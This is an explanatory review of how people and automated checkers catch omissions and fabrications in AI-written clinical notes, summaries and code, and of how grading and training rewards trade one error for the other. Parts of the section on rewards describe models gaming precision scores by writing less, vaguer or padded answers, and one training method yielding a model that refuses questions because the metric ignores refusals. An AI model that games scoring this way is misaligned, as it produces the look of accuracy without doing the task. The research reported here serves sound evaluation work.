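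Detection rates vary much more between experiments than between omissions and insertions. RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* describes an earlier study with the same five error categories, in which senior radiologists found 89.3% of 150 planted errors and less experienced ones averaged 80.0%. Shen and colleagues cite another study in which human readers found only 33% to 69% of factual errors in reports of head scans.

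In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged 1,582 errors in reports with up to seven planted errors each. Of the logged errors, 57% were hallucinations and 9% were omissions. These shares depend on how many errors of each kind the reports contained, so by themselves they don't show that the radiologists were worse at catching omissions. If 9% of the planted errors were omissions, the radiologists may have found both kinds equally well.

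The radiologists logged three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors. On reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged an average of 4.2, so they must have missed some. They also judged 71% of the hallucinations clinically insignificant, although the researchers had designed every planted error to matter. A reviewer who notices an addition may still decide that it is harmless and leave it in, and researchers who score only the corrected text would count that as a miss.

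Reviewers who catch omissions and hallucinations at the same rate will still miss more of whichever is more common. Asgari and colleagues found 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations in their notes. If doctors caught 62% of each, about 109 omissions and 32 hallucinations would remain.

### With and without the source

A doctor who was not at the consultation sees no sign of a silent omission in the note. If the doctor flags 10% of complete notes because they seem thin, they will also flag about 10% of notes that omit an allergy but otherwise read normally. Their detection rate therefore equals their false-alarm rate, regardless of their experience.

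Reviewers can recognize some additions even without the source. A physical examination in the note of a telephone call is suspicious, and so is a patient whose name is that of a chemotherapy drug. Even an LLM judge can use such clues. Without any source document, the best of the eight judge designs that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 51.3% of medical texts with a physician-labeled error, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. But without the source, a plausible addition, such as routine follow-up advice that nobody gave, is as hard to recognize as a silent omission.

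Access to the source probably explains much of the variation in human detection rates. Fox and colleagues found published rates from about 25% to 92%, depending on the task and on whether reviewers had the source. None of those rates measures how often reviewers notice that a fact is missing from its proper section when it appears elsewhere in the note.

**Transcripts.** *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software and Professional Transcriptionists* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 dictated medical notes through two rounds of human review. The speech recognizer, an older system, made 7.4 errors per 100 words. Professional transcriptionists removed about 95% of these errors, leaving 0.4 per 100 words, and the doctors who then reviewed and signed the notes removed about a quarter of the rest, leaving 0.3.

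Transcriptionists work from the recording, while a doctor signing a note usually just reads it, so the difference would be expected if checking against the source helps reviewers catch errors. However, the comparison is unfair because the doctors received only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed. The totals also combine dropped, added and changed words, so it is unclear which kind survived review more often.

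**Translations.** Bilingual reviewers overlook missing and added content even though they have both texts. In the study by Vamvas and Sennrich, linguists confirmed some errors that all three annotators had missed. The linguists had a much easier task, because they judged a specific phrase while the annotators marked every kind of translation error. The study shows that human annotation is incomplete, but it doesn't give a detection rate because nobody had planted a known number of errors.

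Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, concluded that neural machine translation systems make humanlike errors that are harder for students to correct. Fluent text gives editors fewer natural places to stop and check the original. This applies to both additions and omissions, which the study did not compare.

**Summaries of patient records.** Doctors can notice omissions when they know the patient or use the record itself. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient charts. Most comments were positive, but the inaccuracies the physicians reported were more often missing or confusing information than hallucinations. One hallucination described a patient's "moderate" heart valve narrowing as "severe".

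Such comments cannot show that doctors are better at finding omissions. If the summaries contained 100 omissions and 20 hallucinations, for example, doctors who noticed 30% of the omissions and 75% of the hallucinations would report 30 omissions and 15 hallucinations.

### Missing checks in code

The bank transfer function in the earlier example accepted negative amounts because it lacked a check. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) tested whether programmers notice this kind of omission. The researchers asked 146 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review a code change that used input from outside the program without validating it.

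The flaw had two versions. In one, the code put the input directly into a database query, so an attacker could type commands that the database would run. In the other, the code accepted a whole number without checking that it was within sensible limits, which is nearly the same fault as the one in the transfer function.

After the review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Many then found it, so part of the problem was that they had not been looking for a missing check. But 60 of the 146 (41%) still could not find it, even though they knew it was there and, unlike a doctor reading an unfamiliar patient's note, had all the information they needed.

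Developers found the flaw more easily when the code made a possible attack visible. An experienced reviewer can recognize the pattern of input going straight into a database query, but when the code only uses a number, the reviewer has to ask what would happen if it were −100. The experiment shows that reviewers miss many omissions in code, but it had no matching group with planted additions, so it doesn't show that they would have caught more of those.

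### Learning from what is absent

Animals and people learn more easily from something present than from something absent. Jenkins and Sainsbury (1970) demonstrated this with pigeons in *Discrimination learning with the distinctive feature on positive or negative trials*. The birds saw two displays that were identical except for one small mark. When pecking the marked display brought food, the pigeons learned to peck it and ignore the other. When only the unmarked display brought food, they often failed to learn the difference, even though the mark was just as informative.

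*The feature-positive effect in adult human subjects* (Newman, Wolff and Hearst, 1980) reports on people who had to work out which patterns an experimenter counted as correct. They discovered the rule far more easily when it depended on the presence of a symbol than on its absence, a difference known as the feature-positive effect.

If the effect carries over to reviewing, people should catch additions more often than omissions. The evidence for this is weak. The physicians' estimated rates of 35% and 30% differ in the predicted direction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The twelve radiologists caught omissions and insertions equally often, but their task was a poor test of the theory because many of the omissions left a visible contradiction in the text, which gave reviewers something present to notice.

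The pigeon experiments were about learning from feedback, so the effect might matter more for how reviewers improve. A doctor who signs a note with a false diagnosis may hear about it when a colleague or the patient objects. If the note leaves out a relevant symptom, often nobody notices, and the doctor doesn't learn of the mistake. Experience should therefore help reviewers catch additions more than it helps them catch omissions.

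The radiologists' results fit this prediction. Senior radiologists' detection rate was 47 percentage points higher than residents' for insertions, but only 31 points higher for omissions. With 8 insertions and 12 omissions, and different people at each level of experience, these results justify little more than running a larger study.

A better test would use the same facts for both kinds of error. Researchers could take 100 notes, choose one fact in each, and make one version that deletes the fact and another that changes it. Each reviewer would see one version of each note, along with some correct notes to measure false alarms. If reviewers then caught one kind of error more often, the reason could not be that it involved more obvious facts.

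### Relying on an aid

Research on automation bias predicts instead that people who rely on a machine will miss both kinds of error. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch a set of gauges as part of a simulated flight task. Some also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes failed to announce an event or recommended the wrong action. Every student could see the gauges, which were always accurate.

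Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

An AI summary can work like this aid, because a doctor who has the full record may read only the summary. Access to the source does not help reviewers catch errors if they see no reason to open it.

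Later experiments in medicine support both parts of the prediction. The medical students in the prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues missed more harmful prescriptions when the alert system failed to warn them than when they had no alerts, and they also followed false alerts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists thought an AI system had suggested a diagnostic category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

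| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of them had the source, the mammogram, in front of them. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers controlled the suggestions, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate for a real product, so the exact figures may not apply in a clinic.

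The results for patient messages agree better with this research than with the feature-positive effect, since most physicians missed both the factual errors and the omissions. But every physician in that experiment had a draft, and some might have overlooked the blood clot or the ketoacidosis without one, so it is unclear how many of these misses the drafts caused. Asking a second group to answer the same messages from scratch would separate the effect of the draft from the difficulty of the diagnosis.

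## What it costs to review for each kind of error

Opening the source takes time, and how much depends on which error the reviewer is looking for. A reviewer works through the output to find additions and through the source to find omissions. As a rough model:

time to check for additions = N × s

time to check for omissions = M × (r + j) + K × c

N is the number of statements in the output, and s is the time to find support for one. M is the number of sentences in the source, r is the time to read one, and j is the time to decide whether it is important. K is the number of important sentences, and c is the time to look for one of them in the output.

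Suppose a hospital record has 115 sentences, 37 of them important, and its summary has 17 sentences. If s, r, j and c are 15, 4, 2 and 5 seconds (invented values), checking for additions takes a little over 4 minutes and checking for omissions takes almost 15. If the record doubles in length while the summary and the number of important sentences stay the same, checking for omissions takes 26 minutes, while checking for additions takes the same time as before.

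That holds only if the reviewer can search the source or follow a link from each statement to the passage behind it. Even then, an unsupported statement takes longer to check than a supported one, because the reviewer has to confirm that nothing in the source supports it. Without search or links, checking for additions and checking for omissions may both require reading the whole source, and one careful reading could cover both.

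The difference in effort between checking for additions and checking for omissions also depends on the task. A translation has about as many sentences as its source, and nearly all of them matter, so the two checks take about the same effort. In code, checking for additions can take more effort, because a specification with 20 requirements may lead to 500 lines of code.

### Does finding an omission mean redoing the work?

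In 2026, New York's courts adopted a model rule that individual judges may apply. It requires anyone who files a document written with AI to "carefully review" it and make sure that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that lawyers can look up a cited case in a legal database, but nothing in a draft directs them to a binding decision that it omits. They can find that decision only by redoing the research. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, concludes that reviewing the output "cannot discharge the duty, even in principle". A New York judge has complained that AI-generated filings omit binding appellate decisions.

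Williams is right that a reviewer cannot find a silent omission by reading the draft alone. Whether the reviewer must redo all the work is less clear and depends on the source. In legal research the source has no fixed boundary, because the relevant law is whatever a competent researcher would have found. Williams contrasts this with document review in lawsuits, where software picks out the relevant items from a fixed collection and lawyers can measure its recall.

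A patient's record is more like the fixed collection. All of it still has to be read, but a machine could do the first pass and show the reviewer only the doubtful parts. The time saved depends on how many parts are doubtful.

### How CARE sets its thresholds

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a first pass of this kind for medical summaries and measured how much reviewers still have to read. Their system flags summary sentences that may be fabricated and source sentences that may be missing from the summary.

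GPT-5-mini, a fairly cheap model, rates how well the source supports each summary sentence, how important each source sentence is, and how well the summary covers it. It gives each rating five times, as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the system averages the five. The researchers needed documents with known errors to decide which scores should trigger a flag. They had GPT-5, a stronger model, label every sentence, using a human-written summary of the same document as a guide to what was important.

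For fabrications, there is one threshold, and the system flags any summary sentence whose support score is at or below it. A document counts as a failure if even one fabricated sentence goes unflagged. The system chooses the lowest threshold, and so the fewest flags, for which:

(failures + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of labeled documents and α is the risk the hospital will accept, which was 0.15 in the main tests. With 350 labeled documents, up to 51 can fail. The method, called conformal risk control, adds 1 to the numerator to count the next, unseen document as a failure. It guarantees that a new document has on average at most a 15% chance of containing an unflagged fabrication.

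Omissions need two thresholds because the system flags a source sentence only if it seems both important and poorly covered. The researchers measure failure as the share of a document's omissions that the system does not flag. Setting the importance threshold first and adding a coverage filter afterwards does not work, because the filter removes omissions that the first threshold had caught. When the researchers tried this, the system missed an average of between 18.8% and 49.8% of a document's omissions.

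The system instead tests combinations of the two thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the ones that surface the most text:

1. For each combination, it runs a statistical test of whether the average share missed could be above 15%.
2. It stops at the first combination for which it cannot rule this out at the 5% level.
3. Among the combinations that passed, it uses the one that surfaces the fewest sentences.

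The result is 95% confidence that the average share of omissions missed is at most 15%. This requires at least 19 labeled documents, because even a perfect record on 18 could be luck (0.85¹⁸ is 0.054, just over the 5% limit). With fewer, the system shows the reviewer the entire source, so the review is no shorter.

Both guarantees apply only to documents like the ones used for calibration, and only to errors as GPT-5 defines them. The researchers had two clinicians label 46 documents. At the same thresholds, the system flagged 88% of the sentences that the clinicians considered fabricated. It missed about 10% of the omissions in hospital records by either clinician's labels. In consultations, it missed 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, so a hospital's real risk depends partly on whose judgment of importance it uses.

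### How much reading is left

Bedi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of summary, all written by Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model. The last two columns give the average number per document, with the share of all sentences in the summary or source in parentheses.

| Source | Compression | Summary sentences unsupported | Important source sentences omitted | Summary sentences flagged | Source sentences surfaced |
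|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 1.6× | 6.6% | 9.3% | 1.2 (24.4%) | 2.1 (26.4%) |
| Consultations | 1.8× | 4.4% | 11.4% | 3.7 (13.7%) | 15.2 (29.3%) |
| Hospital course | 6.7× | 6.1% | 48.6% | 2.3 (13.5%) | 71.4 (62.0%) |
| All notes from a hospital stay | 10.0× | 8.5% | 61.0% | 8.1 (22.6%) | 235.8 (65.7%) |
| Research articles | 12.9× | 4.4% | 43.5% | 1.0 (7.7%) | 122.4 (72.2%) |

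The paper describes its omission rates only as "per sentence", but they appear to be shares of the important sentences. In the hospital-course documents that clinicians also labeled, GPT-5 labeled 279 omissions among 1,808 source sentences. That is 49% of the 574 important sentences, which matches the table, and 15% of all the sentences.

Fabrication rates have no clear relationship with compression. Omission rates rise with it, from about 10% for the two lightly compressed sources to between 44% and 61% for the other three. The share of the source that a reviewer has to reread also rises, from just over a quarter to between 62% and 72%.

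In the hospital-course task, the system summarizes the notes from a hospital stay. For an average document, a reviewer would have to check 2.3 of the 17 summary sentences for possible fabrication and 71.4 of the 115 source sentences for possible omission, or about 31 source sentences for every summary sentence checked.

Most of this difference exists because omissions were much more common. At the rates above, an average document has about one fabricated sentence and 17 omitted ones. The system catches 86% of the fabrications and 90% of the omissions, so the reviewer reads about 2.6 flagged sentences for each fabrication found and about 4.6 surfaced sentences for each omission found, which is less than twice as many.

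The ratio of 31 is only indicative, because the two guarantees differ. A document fails the fabrication guarantee if even one fabrication is missed, whereas the omission guarantee allows some misses in every document. By the stricter standard, 63% of the hospital-course documents failed, because the system did not surface at least one omission in each. Meeting that standard would require surfacing even more of the source. The omission guarantee requires more statistical certainty, but this adds little work, since a version without the guarantee surfaced 65.9 sentences instead of 71.4.

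Sentence counts also don't measure review time. To check a flagged summary sentence, the reviewer has to search a long record for support, while a surfaced source sentence only has to be compared with a short summary. The amount of review depends on the summarizer too. When GPT-5 wrote the hospital-course summaries, the system flagged 44.8% of their sentences instead of 13.5%, and surfaced a slightly smaller share of the source (57.6%).

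The price of the automated first pass fits the cost model well. For the hospital-course task, rating the summary for support costs $0.008 per document, and rating the source for importance and coverage costs $0.065, about eight times as much. For the notes from a whole stay, rating the source costs about 12 times as much as rating the summary. These multiples are close to the compression ratios of 6.7 and 10. Even the most expensive documents cost $0.87 each, so the reviewer's time is the larger expense.

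### What clinicians did with the flags

The CARE team also tested whether the system helps reviewers. Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper each reviewed 25 summaries of consultations and hospital records. They read the source and the summary, highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, and edited the summary. They could see the system's flags in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random.

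| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or surfaced by the system | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The increase from 50.4% to 79.0% is partly due to the second figure including every omission that the system surfaced, even if the clinician ignored it. The clinicians' own detection rose by only 9.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They highlighted about half of the sentences that the system surfaced.

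The flags did not measurably improve the final summaries either. In GPT-5's relabeling of 70 edited summaries, editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without the flags. Showing reviewers a missing fact evidently does not ensure that they add it to the summary.

One reason may be that, by the paper's own labels, only 17.7% of the surfaced sentences were true omissions. The clinicians' own highlights scored even lower, at 15.2%, which suggests that they and GPT-5 often disagreed about what belonged in a summary. The clinicians also used an earlier version of the system, which surfaced only 56.7% of the omissions, so the current version might help more.

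The results without flags show that rereading the source to find omissions is slow and unreliable. These reviewers had the whole source, knew they were looking for omissions and spent more than 11 minutes on each document, yet they found only half of what GPT-5 had labeled as missing. One of the three found 20%.

### Learning what matters from past summaries

A reviewer could read much less if the system were better at predicting what is important. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) tried to learn what is important from summaries that doctors wrote before LLMs were in wide use. They collected the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, which contained 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini labeled each sentence by whether its content appeared in the doctor's summary, and a much smaller model learned to predict those labels from the notes alone.

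For a new admission, the small model ranks all the sentences by importance. An LLM then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the top 100, and the system reports any that are missing. Because the LLM checks at most 100 sentences, the amount of LLM computation does not grow with the length of the record.

Two clinicians judged the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 admissions, without knowing which system had selected them. The alternative system was similar but used GPT-5-mini to rate the importance of every sentence.

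| Average per ten candidates | OmitEHR | LLM rates every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR took 17.7 to 19.5 seconds per summary and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on which LLM checked for coverage. Having the same LLM also rate every sentence cost about six times as much. Labeling the old summaries was a one-time expense of $678.

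OmitEHR's ten candidates take far less reading than the 71 sentences CARE surfaces for a hospital course, but OmitEHR gives no guarantee about what it misses. Lin and colleagues did not measure recall because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission, which is also why reviewing for omissions is too much work.

The system's recall appears limited. In a separate test, the top 100 sentences contained only 52% of those related to the doctor's summary, and the system never checks sentences outside the top 100. Raising the limit to 400 would include 92% but require four times as many LLM checks. Many of the related sentences repeat the same facts, so the share of distinct facts left unchecked may be smaller.

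The confirmation rates may also be too high. Each candidate came with an LLM-written explanation of its context, and the clinicians saw no decoys to test how readily they approved candidates. More fundamentally, the model learns from what doctors chose to include, so it may treat facts they habitually left out as unimportant.

### Do time savings include rereading the source?

Hospitals adopt AI drafts largely to save doctors' time. If the reported savings leave doctors no time to reread the source, hospitals cannot claim those savings and also rely on doctors to check the source for omissions.

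**Patient messages.** Replies to patients are the easiest case, because the message is short and the doctor has to read it anyway, but the draft still adds reading. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* followed 75 health workers in New York and found that using a draft shortened the time to reply by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, and the system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered. The researchers estimated that reading the draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the message alone. If a message takes 20 seconds to read, each draft that someone reads and rejects wastes 27 seconds, more than a useful draft saves.

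*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, an earlier study of 122 physicians, found that physicians with drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and describes the measured time savings as inconsistent, although many clinicians felt their workload had fallen.

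The two kinds of error also take different amounts of work to correct. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) estimates editing work by comparing a draft with the reply a clinician would want to send and counting the content to delete and add. Deleting an irrelevant paragraph takes a moment, but a clinician has to think of missing content before writing it. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an example from the study, in which a 32-year-old woman on acid reflux medication complained of persistent nausea. The draft suggested changes to her diet, while her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. The researchers have not yet measured how long such edits take.

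**AI scribes.** Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, estimated that a scribe saved 7.1 hours over 248 emergency visits at a Melbourne hospital. Typing all the final notes by hand at an average speed would have taken 17.4 hours. With the scribe, the estimate was 10.3 hours: 0.7 for the software to generate the drafts, 3.1 for the doctors to read them and 6.5 for edits.

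The calculation does not include time for checking the transcript. The saving averages about 103 seconds a note, enough for a doctor to read about 410 words at the study's assumed speed of 238 words a minute. Rereading a longer transcript would cancel the saving. At 150 spoken words a minute, 410 words is less than three minutes of conversation, although some of the recordings were dictation and may have been shorter.

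The doctors nevertheless put back a lot of missing content. They made 872 additions and 271 deletions, and by an automated comparison, 83% of the additions contained information that was already in the transcript. Some of this was probably detail that a doctor liked to include rather than a scribe error. But the high share fits the idea that doctors who remember the consultation can notice omissions without rereading anything. Typing the added text accounts for almost 90% of the estimated editing time, so in these notes missing content took much longer to correct than unwanted content.

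The mix of edits was more even at other clinics. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 edited notes from a California health system and counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. Most changes concerned clinical facts, such as tests, symptoms and medications, and relatively few concerned style. A replacement can correct a false statement or restore a missing detail, as when "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy", so these counts do not show which kind of error took more work.

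Measured savings are about as small as the saving calculated in Melbourne. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that doctors spent 73 seconds less on documentation per visit, a 28% reduction. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a much larger study by Rotenstein and colleagues, which compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with others who did not. Adoption saved 16 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, or one minute per patient for a doctor who sees 16 patients in that time.

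Unlike the Melbourne estimate, these figures include any rereading the doctors did. They probably reread little, since reading a full transcript for every patient would take more than the minute or so they saved. The amount of editing also suggests little rereading. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words in 960 notes and signed 14.9% of the notes without any edits. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, which probably reflects habits as well as errors. Careful editing takes longer, and clinicians in simulations covered by the review *For the record* took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

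Doctors can also limit the work of reviewing by using a scribe only where they expect few errors. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians with complex cases often edited heavily or kept only the sections they considered reliable. British general practitioners seem divided about how much correction is needed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 80% of the 141 users said that scribes reduced their documentation time. While 41% corrected nearly all their documents, 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer.

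**Hospital records.** A reader who has never met the patient can't check a summary from memory, and doctors usually open a summary of a hospital stay to avoid reading the record. In the CARE study, clinicians without flags took 8.4 seconds per source sentence, including editing time. At that pace, they would need about 50 minutes to review the 358.5 sentences of notes from an average stay in the study's longest dataset.

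## How training, grading and length limits shift the balance

Reviewers have little time to find either kind of error, so developers also try to keep models from making them. Many of their methods change how confident a model must be before it writes something. A higher threshold reduces fabricated additions but causes more omissions, and a lower one does the opposite.

### How grading sets a confidence threshold

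In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep inventing answers partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts *k* points for a wrong one and gives 0 for "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right can expect this score from answering:

p − k(1 − p)

The result is above 0 only when *p* is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With no penalty, a model should therefore always answer, however unsure it is. With a penalty of 1 it should answer only above 50% confidence, with a penalty of 3 above 75%, and with a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, the value in the later journal version.)

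Most tests don't penalize wrong answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading guide, an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with some invented facts.

In this invented example, the penalty turns additions into omissions. A model has ten statements it could put in a summary. It is 95% sure of four, 80% sure of three, 60% sure of two and 30% sure of one, and these probabilities are accurate.

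| Penalty *k* | Threshold | Statements written | Expected false statements | Expected true statements left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 75% | 7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 4 | 0.2 | 3.9 |

Raising the penalty *k* from 0 to 1 removes 0.7 false statements and 0.3 true ones. Raising it from 3 to 9 removes another 0.6 false statements but also 2.4 true ones, or four for each false one. At the threshold itself, the ratio of true to false statements removed always equals *k*, so a penalty of 3 means the grader will accept losing as many as three true statements to avoid one false one.

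Answering "I don't know" on a quiz shows that something is missing, but a model writing a summary usually leaves a doubtful statement out silently. A grader could discourage such omissions by also deducting *m* points for every true fact left out, which lowers the threshold to k ÷ (1 + k + m). With *k* at 3 and *m* at 2, the model should write anything it is more than 50% sure of. The scheme Kalai and colleagues propose has no such deduction.

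The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes a test of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
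| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the models see only the question, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini if only right answers count, but a penalty of just 0.1 per wrong answer would reverse the order. Instructing GPT-5-mini to guess raised its right answers by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so without that instruction it gave up roughly one right answer for every ten wrong ones it avoided.

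The exchange was less favorable for stronger models. The researchers had four of them answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two versions disagreed. The changes below follow from the published scores and are accurate to about a point:

| Model | Fewer wrong answers | Fewer right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 points | 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 30 points | 7 points |
| Grok 4 | 32 points | 13 points |
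| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 points | 3 points |

The filter lowered every model's accuracy, which gives a developer who competes on accuracy a reason not to use it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can decide whether to guess based on the penalty for a wrong answer. This works as intended only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The models almost always abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but still not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the filter, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

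Three of the four researchers work or used to work for OpenAI. Their experiments show that accuracy scores favor guessing. But they did not train any model under different penalties, so the experiments do not show how much of the fabrication in current models is caused by those scores.

### Rewarding precision

Developers can also build the incentive into training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score is precision alone, an answer with one true fact scores higher than an answer with 49 true facts and one false one. The model can therefore improve its score by writing less, or by replacing "she worked in Lyon and Turin" with "she worked in Europe".

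*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several training methods on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reported both precision and the number of supported facts. The scoring program, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims and checks each against web search results. The model answered from memory instead of summarizing a document, so the results apply to summaries only by analogy. The figures below are averages over six sets of questions. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

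| Training | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitating its own most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| The same, then learning from pairs of more and less precise answers | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning: precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reinforcement learning: precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
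| Reinforcement learning: precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning: precision, relevance and a large bonus for detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

As expected, imitation raised precision by 10.9 points but lost a quarter of the supported facts. For the next method, the researchers used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%, because precise answers tend to be shorter and the model would otherwise have learned to be brief.

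Surprisingly, the precision reward in the fourth row increased the number of facts. One reason may be that the formula divides the supported claims by the total plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. This lowers the scores of very short answers most, so one supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while nine out of ten score 0.82. GPT-4o still chose the original model's answers more often, and the researchers found that some of the added facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Neither precision nor a count of true facts penalizes this kind of over-inclusion. Adding a relevance score, based on an LLM's comparison with the original model's answer, raised the preference rate above 50%.

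*Only Say What You Know* (2026) likewise explains the detail and relevance terms as protection against very short answers and similar shortcuts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds recall to the reward, using a checklist of facts. The checklist contains only facts the original model already knew and could state correctly, so the recall term gives no credit for covering anything else. A gap in the list can also mislead training, just as a faulty answer key can.

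An independent test of such methods was disappointing. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained the same small model with five published methods, including the one from Chen and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. These are the results for 490 short biographies:

| Method | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
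| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.472 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.436 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.468 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.440 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.466 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.019 |

Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by 20, capped at 1, so it counts supported claims without considering their importance. FAITH has the highest precision because it was trained on short quiz answers and writes almost nothing when asked for a biography. On another set of questions, its precision was 0.101 because Amatya and colleagues assigned zero precision to answers without any claims. Excluding those answers raises it to 0.781.

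KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. By this part of the reward, answering has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance only when the model is more than 67% confident. In attempts to reproduce the original results, some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. KnowRL's released model declines most SimpleQA questions, and its published score rose partly because the metric ignores refusals.

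FactGRPO's failure here is weak evidence against the original result, because Amatya and colleagues trained it for a tenth of the original number of steps, updated only a small set of added parameters, and ran each method only once. But no independent group has yet confirmed the large gains in both precision and detail.

The scoring program can cause a model to omit true facts. When two people checked 300 claims, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, counting only the claims on which both people agreed. A true fact that a web search fails to confirm lowers the reward as much as a false one, so training may lead a model to leave out obscure facts that it could have stated correctly.

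### Rewarding length

Human raters and LLM judges can create the opposite incentive. If raters like longer answers, each extra statement earns a bonus *b* whether or not it is true, and the confidence threshold falls to (k − b) ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty *k* of 3 and a bonus of 1, the model should write anything it is more than 50% sure of, compared with 75% without the bonus. If the bonus is larger than the penalty, it should write everything. The reward per word in older translation systems had a similar effect.

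In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, making the bonus for detail ten times larger raised the number of supported facts per answer from 32.8 to 44.2 and the number of unsupported claims from 12.8 to 17.0. Precision stayed at 67%, so a reader who saw only that figure would miss the four extra unsupported claims in each answer.

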